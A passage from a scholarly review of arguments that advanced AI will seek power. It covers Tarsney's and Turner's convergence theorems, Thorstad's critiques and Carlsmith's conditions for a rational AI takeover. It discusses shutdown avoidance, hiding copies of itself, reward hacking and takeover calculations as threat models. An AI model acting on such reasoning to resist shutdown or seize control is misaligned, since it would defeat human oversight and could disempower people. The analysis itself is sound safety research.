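Both results hold if we allow only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs. A swap that turns the first set into the second also turns the second into the first, so symmetry makes the two preferences equally likely. Turner and colleagues had built this restriction into their definition of a copy. Inclusion and interiority don't depend on symmetry, so they don't need the restriction, and the objection that agents value similar outcomes similarly doesn't affect them.

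Even with the correction, permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, the first with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more by permuted inclusion, because swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 always goes up, and an agent that prefers outcome 2 always goes down, so each direction is equally likely. The second lottery makes agents that prefer outcome 2 better off, but they would go down even without it.

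### Why no ranking covers every choice

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply. The two rankings that use relabelling cover more choices but still leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that places every position on one scale can predict what random agents will do.

With three outcomes, his proof compares an option to eliminate with an option to boost. Eliminating lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Boosting lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. He then considers an easily pleased agent, which gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0, and a hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0.

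| Agent | Best result from eliminating | Best result from boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 = 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The easily pleased agent eliminates its one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent boosts its one good outcome. Both kinds of goal can come from symmetric distributions, which a small adjustment makes regular. A scale that ranks eliminating above boosting is therefore wrong when nearly all agents are hard to please. A scale that ranks boosting above eliminating is wrong when nearly all agents are easily pleased, and one that ranks them equally is wrong in both cases.

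Tarsney mentions one natural measure, which averages the highest probability that the agent can give to each set of outcomes. The average is about 0.69 for eliminating and 0.65 for boosting, so eliminating scores higher, although every hard-to-please agent would boost.

The agent's choice depends on where its middle outcome falls between its worst and its best. It will eliminate if the middle outcome is more than a third of the way up, and boost if it is less. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent eliminates with probability 2/3. But that figure depends on the uniform distribution, and we don't have to use that distribution just because we don't know the agent's utilities.

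The robot on the slippery floor is another example. Most placements of the rewards 10, 9.5 and 0 favour the switch, but only a third of the placements of 10, 5 and 0 do. Tarsney's result goes further than Ofer's objection about chance because it also rules out any other definition of power that would cover all such decisions.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence becomes more useful for prediction if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no position could be better for any goal. This is true whether the agent is easily pleased or hard to please.

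Nobody will ever have absolute power in this sense, and Tarsney allows that such power may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For instance, an agent that has seized power can no longer bring about a history in which it never did. But expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1 and it can bring about any outcome with a probability of 99 percent, it can achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99.

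How much an agent gains from power still depends on its alternatives. The hard-to-please agent could otherwise get 0.6 by boosting, so it would try for a position worth 0.99 even at a 39 percent risk of ending up with nothing. The easily pleased agent already gets 1 by eliminating its one bad outcome, so it has no reason to try. This is Grace's point about modest goals, and Tarsney likewise makes an exception for agents that can expect very desirable results without seeking power or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

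Tarsney contrasts this with a future in which AI agents live among many others, as powerful people do now. Nobody there can hope for anything close to absolute power, and trying to gain power is risky and may mean giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life". In such a world, he says, convergence may be of little use for predicting what the agents will do. His theorems don't address which future we should expect, which is a question about technology and politics.

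### What the new framework adds

Tarsney names Turner and colleagues' work as the closest precedent for his positive results. Both papers define power by the range of things an agent can bring about, and both use reshuffled goals to define "most". Turner and colleagues' agent collects discounted rewards from states forever, while Tarsney's agent can assign any utilities to final outcomes. If a robot wants to visit dock A exactly once, for example, Tarsney can make "visited once" an outcome, but rewards for being in a state can express that goal only if the state also records past visits.

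In his August 2021 post, Turner had already extended his theorems to agents that maximise expected utility over finite sets of lotteries, so the gain in generality is smaller than this comparison suggests. Tarsney's main additions are interiority, which can be used to predict the choice of every agent that has any preferences, and the proof that no complete ranking can work.

His framework also leaves out goal preservation, one of Bostrom's convergent goals. He assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change, so they never have to decide whether to protect their goals. He also assumes that they maximise expected utility, although he doubts the common argument for this, which is that any agent that doesn't is open to sure losses and that training will remove this weakness.

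Tarsney doesn't say how much more likely a random agent is to choose power, except in the case of interiority. He remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. To calculate that, we would need good reasons for choosing a particular goal distribution and for assuming how bad failure would be.

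### From having options to controlling resources

Under Tarsney's definitions, an agent can gain power without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any other topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any topping by asking. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the proof to others.

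Levinstein and Rushing examined this gap in *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023), a month before Gallow posted his draft. They distinguish three things that people call power.

- Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal whatever happens. For example, a traveller with money for a taxi can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down.
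- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

Tarsney's rankings are about goal-agnostic power. Levinstein and Rushing argue that a capable agent with a distant goal will generally seek goal-robust power, but that humans have most to fear from resource control. Whether seeking goal-robust power leads an agent to seek control over resources depends on its goal and abilities. The US presidency gives a person enormous control over resources but would get in the way of a career in professional baseball. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might seize chip factories, or it might decide that a healthy economy that keeps improving chips is a safer source of them.

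They therefore recommend agnosticism about whether an advanced AI would seek control in a way that threatens humanity, and personally estimate a 25 percent chance that it would. The estimate, which they do not derive from a model, reflects their uncertainty about which goals an AI will have and which plans will best serve those goals, and Tarsney's theorems reduce neither uncertainty.

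## Does wanting some power mean wanting enough to disempower humanity?

An agent that seeks control over some resources may stop far short of taking over the world. Thorstad compares this with people's interest in money. He very much hopes to receive his salary each month, but far fewer people would rob a bank than want a salary, and hardly anyone tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. One reason is that it wouldn't work, but most people also find the idea unappealing.

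The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that many agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse has a 90 percent chance of meeting its targets. A backup generator would raise that to 95 percent, and the AI can get one by asking. Control of the world would raise it to 99 percent, but an attempt to take control would fail four times in ten, and people would then shut the AI down. If it made the attempt, its chance of meeting its targets would be 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 percent. So the AI will ask for the generator and won't try to take control.

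Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree sharply about how likely AI systems that seek some power are to gain enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith estimated that if AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, there was a 40 percent chance that they would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. Thorstad, reviewing Carlsmith's report, put that chance at 0.5 percent.

Thorstad has published his case in two versions. In his November 2024 working paper, he raises five challenges to the power-seeking theorems and applies them to two models, one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and the other by Turner and colleagues. In his June 2026 paper, he discusses only Turner and colleagues' model in detail and lists three challenges. He also adds a reply to an informal argument that starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals.

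| Challenge | What is wrong, according to Thorstad | In the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting | The theorems support a different claim from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Kept |
| Wise fool | The agents are brilliant strategists with very simple minds | No longer listed |
| Designer neutrality | The theorems leave out what designers will do | Partly replaced by the point about permutations |
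| Threat durability | Some of the dangers have easy fixes | Kept |
| Amorality | The agents lack moral understanding or motivation | No longer listed, but used in other arguments |
| Motivational inertness | Reshuffling an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do | New as a separate challenge |

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' results most naturally support a claim he calls Shutdown Avoidance, which is that an AI whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist attempts to shut it down. The claim would answer someone who says we could simply unplug a dangerous machine, but it assumes that the machine has dangerous goals.

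This reading understates how general the theorems are. Turner and colleagues' count covers the permutations of any reward function, including harmless ones, so it gives an ordinary delivery robot a reason to avoid being switched off too. A defender could argue that such robots will come into conflict with people who want to switch them off. Thorstad replies that this leads to catastrophe only if the agents think they have to disempower all of humanity to stay on. An AI might instead hide a copy of itself, or work so well that nobody wants to switch it off.

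Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap, offering the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others only as a conjecture. Thorstad adds that their definition of power doesn't help close it. An agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whether it wants to rule the world, save the whales or drink green tea. Levinstein and Rushing made a similar point in 2023 when they distinguished power to achieve goals from control over resources.

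Thorstad found Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about taking resources unsurprising, because everyone already knew that an agent with no interest in people would treat them badly. He wrote that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The power-seeking argument should also cover agents that do care about people. According to the theorems, such an agent will take resources from the human region if it gains enough elsewhere. But most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another, and often they should. For a catastrophe, the agent must find it worthwhile to take so much that humanity never recovers, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't show that an AI will probably face such a trade-off.

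Thorstad observed that moral philosophers have long studied how to avoid extreme trade-offs. For example, they have proposed absolute limits on what one may do for the greater good, and utilities with a maximum. He also noted that somebody must set the weight the agent gives to the human region. If the designers make that weight large, the agent will bring resources into the region instead of taking them out.

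That answers only half of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worry, because giving the region a large weight would not help the people who live there if the agent wants the region arranged in the wrong way. Thorstad replies that the other half depends on a premise about human preferences that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not prove.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues haven't identified a durable threat, meaning one we cannot easily fix. He supports this by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

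To add Dreamland to the corridor with three charging docks, we replace the off switch with a door to *m* dream states. If the robot is fully patient and no two rewards are the same, the best of the *m* + 3 places where it could settle is a dream state in *m* out of every *m* + 3 placements of the rewards.

| Alternative to the three docks | Share of placements that favour it |
|---|---|
| Off switch | 1/4 |
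| Dreamland with 3 states | 1/2 |
| Dreamland with 9 states | 3/4 |
| Dreamland with 997 states | 99.7% |

The reasoning that made most reward functions favour the docks now makes most of them favour counting sheep.

Thorstad sees two possible replies. Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that 997 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand dream states are worth no more to the agent than a single off state, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

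Ofer made much the same objection in 2021, using the security camera example. Turner answered that realistic goals have more structure, which is close to the second reply to Dreamland. Thorstad's version is easier to understand and adds that the danger would be easy to fix if we took the count literally.

The second reply may preserve more of the original conclusion than Thorstad allows. Suppose the robot cares only about the outside world. Then all the dream states have the same reward, while the three docks can have different ones. There are again four rewards to distribute, and Dreamland has the highest in only a quarter of the placements. This result assumes that the robot's goals distinguish between docks but not between dreams. That is a reasonable assumption about what a delivery robot wants, but Thorstad is right that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

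A real Dreamland would also be less safe than the one in the model, where nothing can disturb the agent once it is inside. A computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and somebody might unplug it. If its goal is to keep counting for ever, it has the same reason to avoid being unplugged as Omohundro's chess robot has.

In 2024, Thorstad had suggested more practical fixes. An agent could estimate the probability *j* that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by *j*². An act worth 100 with *j* = 0.1 would then count as 1, so the agent would prefer an act worth 20 with *j* = 0.99, which would count as about 19.6. But if a catastrophic act were worth 10,000, it would count as 100 even with *j* = 0.1, and the agent would choose it. His other suggestion, to ignore every act for which *j* falls below a threshold, avoids this problem. Both fixes depend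 on good estimates of *j*, though, and an agent that searches through enough plans may find one whose *j* it has badly overestimated. Hacking the sensors, as the AI does in Jenner and Treutlein's example, is a plan of this kind.

### An agent and its reshuffled values

The 2026 paper contains a more direct attack on the use of permutations. In an environment taken from Turner and colleagues, an agent starts in a hall and can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't go back. Each room has an entrance and two inner places. On the right, the agent can stay at either inner place or move between them. On the left, it can stay at only one of them, although it can visit the other and return. Thorstad gives the agent these rewards:

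| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 |
| The two inner places on the left | 2 and 2 |
| The two inner places on the right | 1 and 1 |
| The hall and the two entrances | 0 each |

This agent will shut itself down, since nothing else is worth 3. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the places on the right, it will go right. If we instead swap the rewards for shutdown and the place on the left where it can stay, it will go left.

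There are 1,680 ways to arrange the eight rewards. For a fully patient agent, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 (19 percent), ties for best in 149, and is worse than entering a room in the remaining 1,210 (72 percent). The agent still shuts itself down, because it acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad calls facts about the rearrangements "motivationally inert".

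The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had one of the other arrangements. We would then be lucky to have an agent that shuts itself down, and if we trained many similar agents, we should expect most of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad responds with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to arrange the four values, and in 18 of them committing a crime would be his best option. But he could not easily have had those values, and adding more possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

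Insiders had already said much of this, Garfinkel in his example of aeroplane windows and Turner and colleagues in their own caveats about orbits. Thorstad adds a distinction between two uses of the count. We can't use it to predict what a particular agent will do, and we can use it to draw conclusions about other agents only if training could easily have produced the reshuffled values.

His example gives weaker support to the claim that training could not easily have done so. We know from long experience that most people with an ordinary upbringing do not murder old ladies. We have no comparable experience with superintelligent machines, and the CoinRun player acquired the wrong goal from training that seemed to work. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He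 may be right, but we also need to know whether the agent would act on that conclusion.

The objection also has less force against Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which Thorstad mentions but doesn't examine. They count only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, so we can't dismiss those goals as ruled out by training, although training may still favour some over others.

### Knowing better and caring

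Thorstad complained in 2024 that many arguments portray an AI as a wise fool, able to defeat humanity from a weak starting position and against active opposition, but unable to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. He added that researchers model such an AI with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thinking. He acknowledged that others raised this problem before him, including Richard Loosemore in 2014 and Ben Goertzel in 2015, who both worked on AI.

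The complaint about the theorems is only partly fair. A reward function represents what an agent wants without specifying how it thinks. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover any decision rule that depends only on expected utilities, however sophisticated the reasoning behind it. But Turner and Tadepalli also speculated that advanced training would give agents internal goals that lead them to seek power, and Thorstad is right that this claim needs its own argument.

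In his challenge about amorality, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't just assume that a superintelligent one would fail to see why disempowering humanity is wrong. It might see this and not care. Thorstad allows for that possibility but says someone has to argue for it. The orthogonality thesis is not enough, because it claims only that such a system is possible.

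The informal argument that Thorstad added in 2026, which he calls the argument from misalignment, tries to supply the missing support:

1. Humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.
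3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would probably do so.

Thorstad objects that "misaligned" must mean something much stronger in the second premise than in the first. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent treats some kind of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent may count disempowerment as very bad, but some other goal can outweigh it. For example, an AI that gave disempowerment a value of −1,000,000 and every paperclip a value of 1 would disempower humanity for 1,000,001 extra paperclips.

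Researchers have found many smaller failures. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. In an environment with many keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a much larger failure of the same kind, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

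Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living people with tumours, it refused, saying its goal was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring chests. Thorstad concludes that language models are much less likely than simple game-playing agents to exploit a badly stated goal, and that larger failures become less likely as systems encounter more varied situations.

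In Russell's story the AI takes an instruction literally, but in the conversations GPT-4o understood what a person giving that instruction would want. This is good evidence that an argument relying on machines failing to understand plain requests is much weaker now than when researchers expected to write goals out as formulas.

But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the chance. A person can explain why bribery is wrong and still take a bribe. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, many models did things they would probably have called wrong if asked. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". If models hiding dangerous goals refuse his question as often as harmless models do, a refusal gives us no reason to think that a model is harmless.

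Rewards can also cause problems even when a model understands its instructions. If training rewards a model for appearing to succeed, it may learn to do that even though it knows this isn't what people want. And however varied its training is, the model's first real opportunity to take over the world may come only afterward. Thorstad's reply gives us reason to doubt that small failures will grow into catastrophic ones, but it doesn't rule this out.

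### When a takeover would be rational

Writing on a blog in 2023, Thorstad criticised Carlsmith's report. More power would help a toddler or a toad to achieve its goals, he wrote, but it doesn't follow that a toad will try to disempower humanity. Carlsmith answered in July 2024, before either of these papers appeared, with *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which sets out what has to be true before an AI would rationally attempt a takeover.

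- The AI can make plans and carry them through, its plans actually drive its behaviour, and the plans it considers include a takeover.
- It cares about some outcome in the world, and far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and then be useful.
- It prefers its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative.

The last condition depends on five factors, which we can combine roughly as follows. Let *B* be the value the AI places on its best peaceful option, *A* the value of the world it would control after a successful takeover, and *I* its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt and *p* the probability of success. The AI will attempt a takeover if

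*p* × (*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

Suppose the AI values the world after a takeover at 1 and its best peaceful option at 0.9.

| Situation | *p* | *I* | *F* | Value of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is very easy and requires nothing the AI dislikes | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Takeover is harder | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| It also requires deception, which the AI dislikes | 70% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 |
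| Failure would also be very bad for the AI | 70% | 0.2 | −1 | 0.26 |

The AI makes the attempt only in the first situation. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it, assumes something like that situation. If an AI can take over the world easily and by many different routes, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. The AI can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight benefit from ruling the world is enough reason to try. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it really has produced a paperclip. If the attempt had even a 1 percent chance of getting that paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less attractive.

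Carlsmith concedes that the argument has gaps even when takeover is easy. An AI might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but it may only be able to conquer one by first destroying it with nuclear weapons. It may also have other goals that the takeover would disrupt. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. A month-long campaign to conquer the world would make the paperclip a little more certain but ruin the week. One can answer that the AI will be powerful enough to have both, but this assumes even greater power.

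Carlsmith wrote that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting such trade-offs, and he credited Thorstad, Gallow, Garfinkel and others with pressing the point. A commenter on his essay said that the report had ignored the costs and benefits of a takeover altogether. Carlsmith disagreed, because the report had described how people might give an AI reasons to cooperate, much as an employer pays a contractor but keeps him out of the company's bank account, and the commenter withdrew the criticism.

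Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report. He had argued that an AI with the wrong goals would seek power in some of the situations it could face. But the AI is a real danger only if it would seek power in the situations it will actually face, and whether it would depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. He no longer sees a clean argument that AI systems that cannot easily take over will seek power in harmful ways. Instead, he sees a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

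This accepts most of Thorstad's objection for weaker systems but rejects it for extremely powerful ones. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit might be true if takeover were very easy. He would probably say that people could give an AI moral motives strong enough to make it refuse to take over even then, just as he would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In Carlsmith's terms, either *I* would be high on every route, or *A* would be low because the AI did not want a world without human freedom.

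Two commenters on the essay disagreed with Carlsmith in opposite directions. One expected *B* to be close to zero, because an AI's values would have almost nothing in common with ours and it would get little of what it wanted by cooperating. If *B* is 0.01, the AI loses nothing beyond *B* by failing, and it has no inhibitions, it should try as soon as *p* is above 1 percent. Matthew Barnett, who has argued that AI systems will prefer trade to conquest, objected that even an easy takeover may not be worthwhile. An AI could sell its labour, grow rich legally and buy an enormous number of paperclips. If war would destroy more than the AI could gain from it, the AI would end up with fewer paperclips even if it were certain to win.

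Barnett's objection is sound as far as the calculation goes, since *p* = 1 does not by itself make *A* larger than *B*. But the AI would have to expect a very good deal to prefer trade. If it could own a tenth of the world's resources by trading, and valued every paperclip equally, trade would be better only if a takeover destroyed more than nine tenths of those resources. An AI with more modest goals might be content with a tenth.

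Carlsmith also notes that a takeover could begin with AI systems that each seek a little more freedom, somewhat more resources or better odds of survival, rather than with one that wants to rule the world. Many small steps, each sensible on its own, could together leave people with little control. The warehouse example leaves out this route from Goal Pursuit to catastrophe. Carlsmith still expects that in most takeovers, AI systems would at some point aim directly at taking over. If none did, the danger would depend on whether people noticed the steps and could reverse them.

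### What counts as disempowerment

Whether an AI wants enough power to disempower humanity also depends on what "disempower" means. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings.

- People are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them.
- They are incapacitated if they lose the power to build flourishing lives.
- They are disenfranchised if they can no longer influence the key decisions that shape civilisation.

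Disempowerment can mean being dominated, disenfranchised or incapacitated. If machines seized control, ruled well and let people live long and happy lives, those people would be dominated and probably disenfranchised, but not incapacitated. Bales argues that humanity could be disempowered in many senses without an existential catastrophe. Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't make disempowerment likely in any of these three senses. For example, an agent that most wants to be off has the most power, by their definition, when it is off and has no control over anybody.

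Garfinkel had asked Carlsmith about this ambiguity in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report, but thought "permanent disempowerment" most needed clarification. He asked whether it would cover the world of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the emulations counted as human and on how far people had intended the change. He regarded it as an edge case if people had lost control through a series of voluntary trades but most of them would not have wanted the result on reflection.

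Carlsmith also counted people as disempowered in futures where they aren't persecuted but lack the resources to pursue their aims, especially on the scale of the cosmos. By that standard, humanity could keep the Earth, govern itself and flourish, and still be disempowered because machines controlled the rest of the galaxy. In Bales's terms, people in this future would be neither dominated nor incapacitated.

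A broad meaning of "disempowerment" makes it easier for an AI's ambitions to count as disempowering humanity, but harder to show that the result would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 95 percent probability that disempowerment, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. That figure is easy to accept if disempowerment means death or imprisonment. If disempowerment also includes a flourishing Earth in a galaxy run by machines, whether the figure is plausible depends on how much value humanity loses by not controlling the other stars.

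## Must a capable agent have stable goals and pursue the means to them?

Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover, like Gallow's and Tarsney's models, describe an agent that values outcomes consistently and does whatever it expects to serve those values best. Omohundro had argued that self-improving machines would become such agents. Insiders and philosophers have questioned his argument, and philosophers have also asked what it means for an action to serve a goal and whether a rational agent has to keep its goals.

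### The money pump

A trader can profit from an agent whose preferences go round in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will always pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. The trader swaps its tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea. The agent has its tea back but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

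A coherence argument generalises from such cases:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done.
2. A highly capable AI will not do this, because its developers or the AI itself will have removed such weaknesses.
3. So a highly capable AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

The mathematics behind the first premise comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

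- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

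The tea drinker violates transitivity. To complete the argument, we would need a similar way of losing for each of the other conditions.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Many readers took the conclusion to imply that a capable AI would pursue goals in the ordinary sense and gather resources for them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this does not follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

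A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises utility if we assign 1 to the complete history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Yet it takes nothing from anyone. Similarly, the tea drinker may just enjoy swapping drinks. Gallow later used the same construction to show that, in a grand world, infinitely many desires favour any given act.

Shah later gave another reason to doubt that the theorem could predict danger. If an AI could foresee everything with certainty, probability would play no part in its choices, and the theorem would imply little more than that it ranks outcomes in a consistent order. With ten outcomes, we could describe its choices with a ranked list of ten instead of recording all 45 pairs. Nobody would infer from the existence of such a list that the AI will take over the world. Yet an AI with perfect foresight would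 hardly be less dangerous than an ordinary one, so whatever makes it dangerous must be in what it ranks highly.

Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he denies that the theorem is a reason to expect them. A critic who returned to the post years later objected that training would remove strange preferences about whole histories, because most training rewards later results and would penalise a system that wasted energy going round in circles. Another commenter agreed that this was a good argument, but pointed out that it draws on facts about training to give a reason to think an AI will care about outcomes. The coherence argument had left that reason out.

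In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but defended the weaker claim that it can make some behaviour more likely. An agent can look coherent from outside even when its preferences conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we should expect the second to move once the couple settle their argument.

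Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Perhaps it wanted exactly that series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to correct itself. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and it may lose out to better assistants.

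Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself has more effect on the world. She also expects the agent's preferences to stay close to the original ones. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on something like twelve rather than acquire an unrelated desire. She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

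Shah answered that the argument works if we begin with an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but that we have then assumed the agent is goal-directed. Grace's point still holds, because developers do build systems to achieve simple things. But it gives only limited support to the convergence thesis. A coherent gym assistant would go back to the $5 membership. It would waste less in pursuing its goals, but it would not acquire larger ones, so Grace's later objection about what it would take to rule the universe would still apply.

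### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against the first premise in 2023. He examined the theorems cited in its support and found that none established it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four conditions with expected utility but has nothing to do with losing money. The complete class theorem is about strategies that do worse than they could, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

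Thornley thinks an AI could violate completeness without losing anything. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you valued them exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what he calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. You hold the egg and a dollar, and he offers you the album for both. You don't prefer what you have to the album, so you may agree. He then offers you the egg alone for the album, and if you agree again, you end up with the egg but have lost the dollar.

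But your preferences don't force you to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that you follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. If you have given up the egg with a dollar for the album, you then refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which you don't consider worse than the egg with a dollar. He proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them.

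One insider, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, had already proposed that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Such an agent refuses to give up the egg for the album, so the trader can't take its dollar. But it misses a free dollar if the trader would next have offered the egg and a dollar for the album. Thornley's rule avoids both losses.

Shah replied that he had made Thornley's basic point in 2018, when he wrote that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences. He also proved a small coherence theorem showing that an agent nobody can money-pump must have transitive preferences. Thornley answered that this result was still far from expected utility theory. He agreed with Shah's earlier points, but he had added a precise description of an agent that violates the theory and a rule that protects that agent.

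Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but argues that they don't support continuity. Consider an AI that regards infinite suffering as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. This isn't a certain loss, because the penny reduces the risk, though paying for so small a reduction may seem extravagant. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploitable" and sees no good reason to assume that every advanced AI will avoid being one.

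Bales considers weaker versions of the argument, which treat continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a theory that does without it. But a theory with fewer conditions allows more kinds of behaviour, so it may predict very little. He therefore asks separately whether knowing that an AI maximises expected utility would help us, which is close to Shah's question. He concludes that in some cases finding out what goals an AI is likely to develop matters more than modelling how it decides.

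Thornley and Bales showed more precisely than the insiders where the first premise fails, although they disagree about completeness. Shah's objection weakens the argument for power-seeking more, because it would hold even if the premise were true. An AI with gaps in its preferences may also still be harmful. For example, an AI that can't rank paperclips against stamps may still prefer a thousand of each to ten of each, and so have a use for a bigger factory.

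### What it takes to promote a goal

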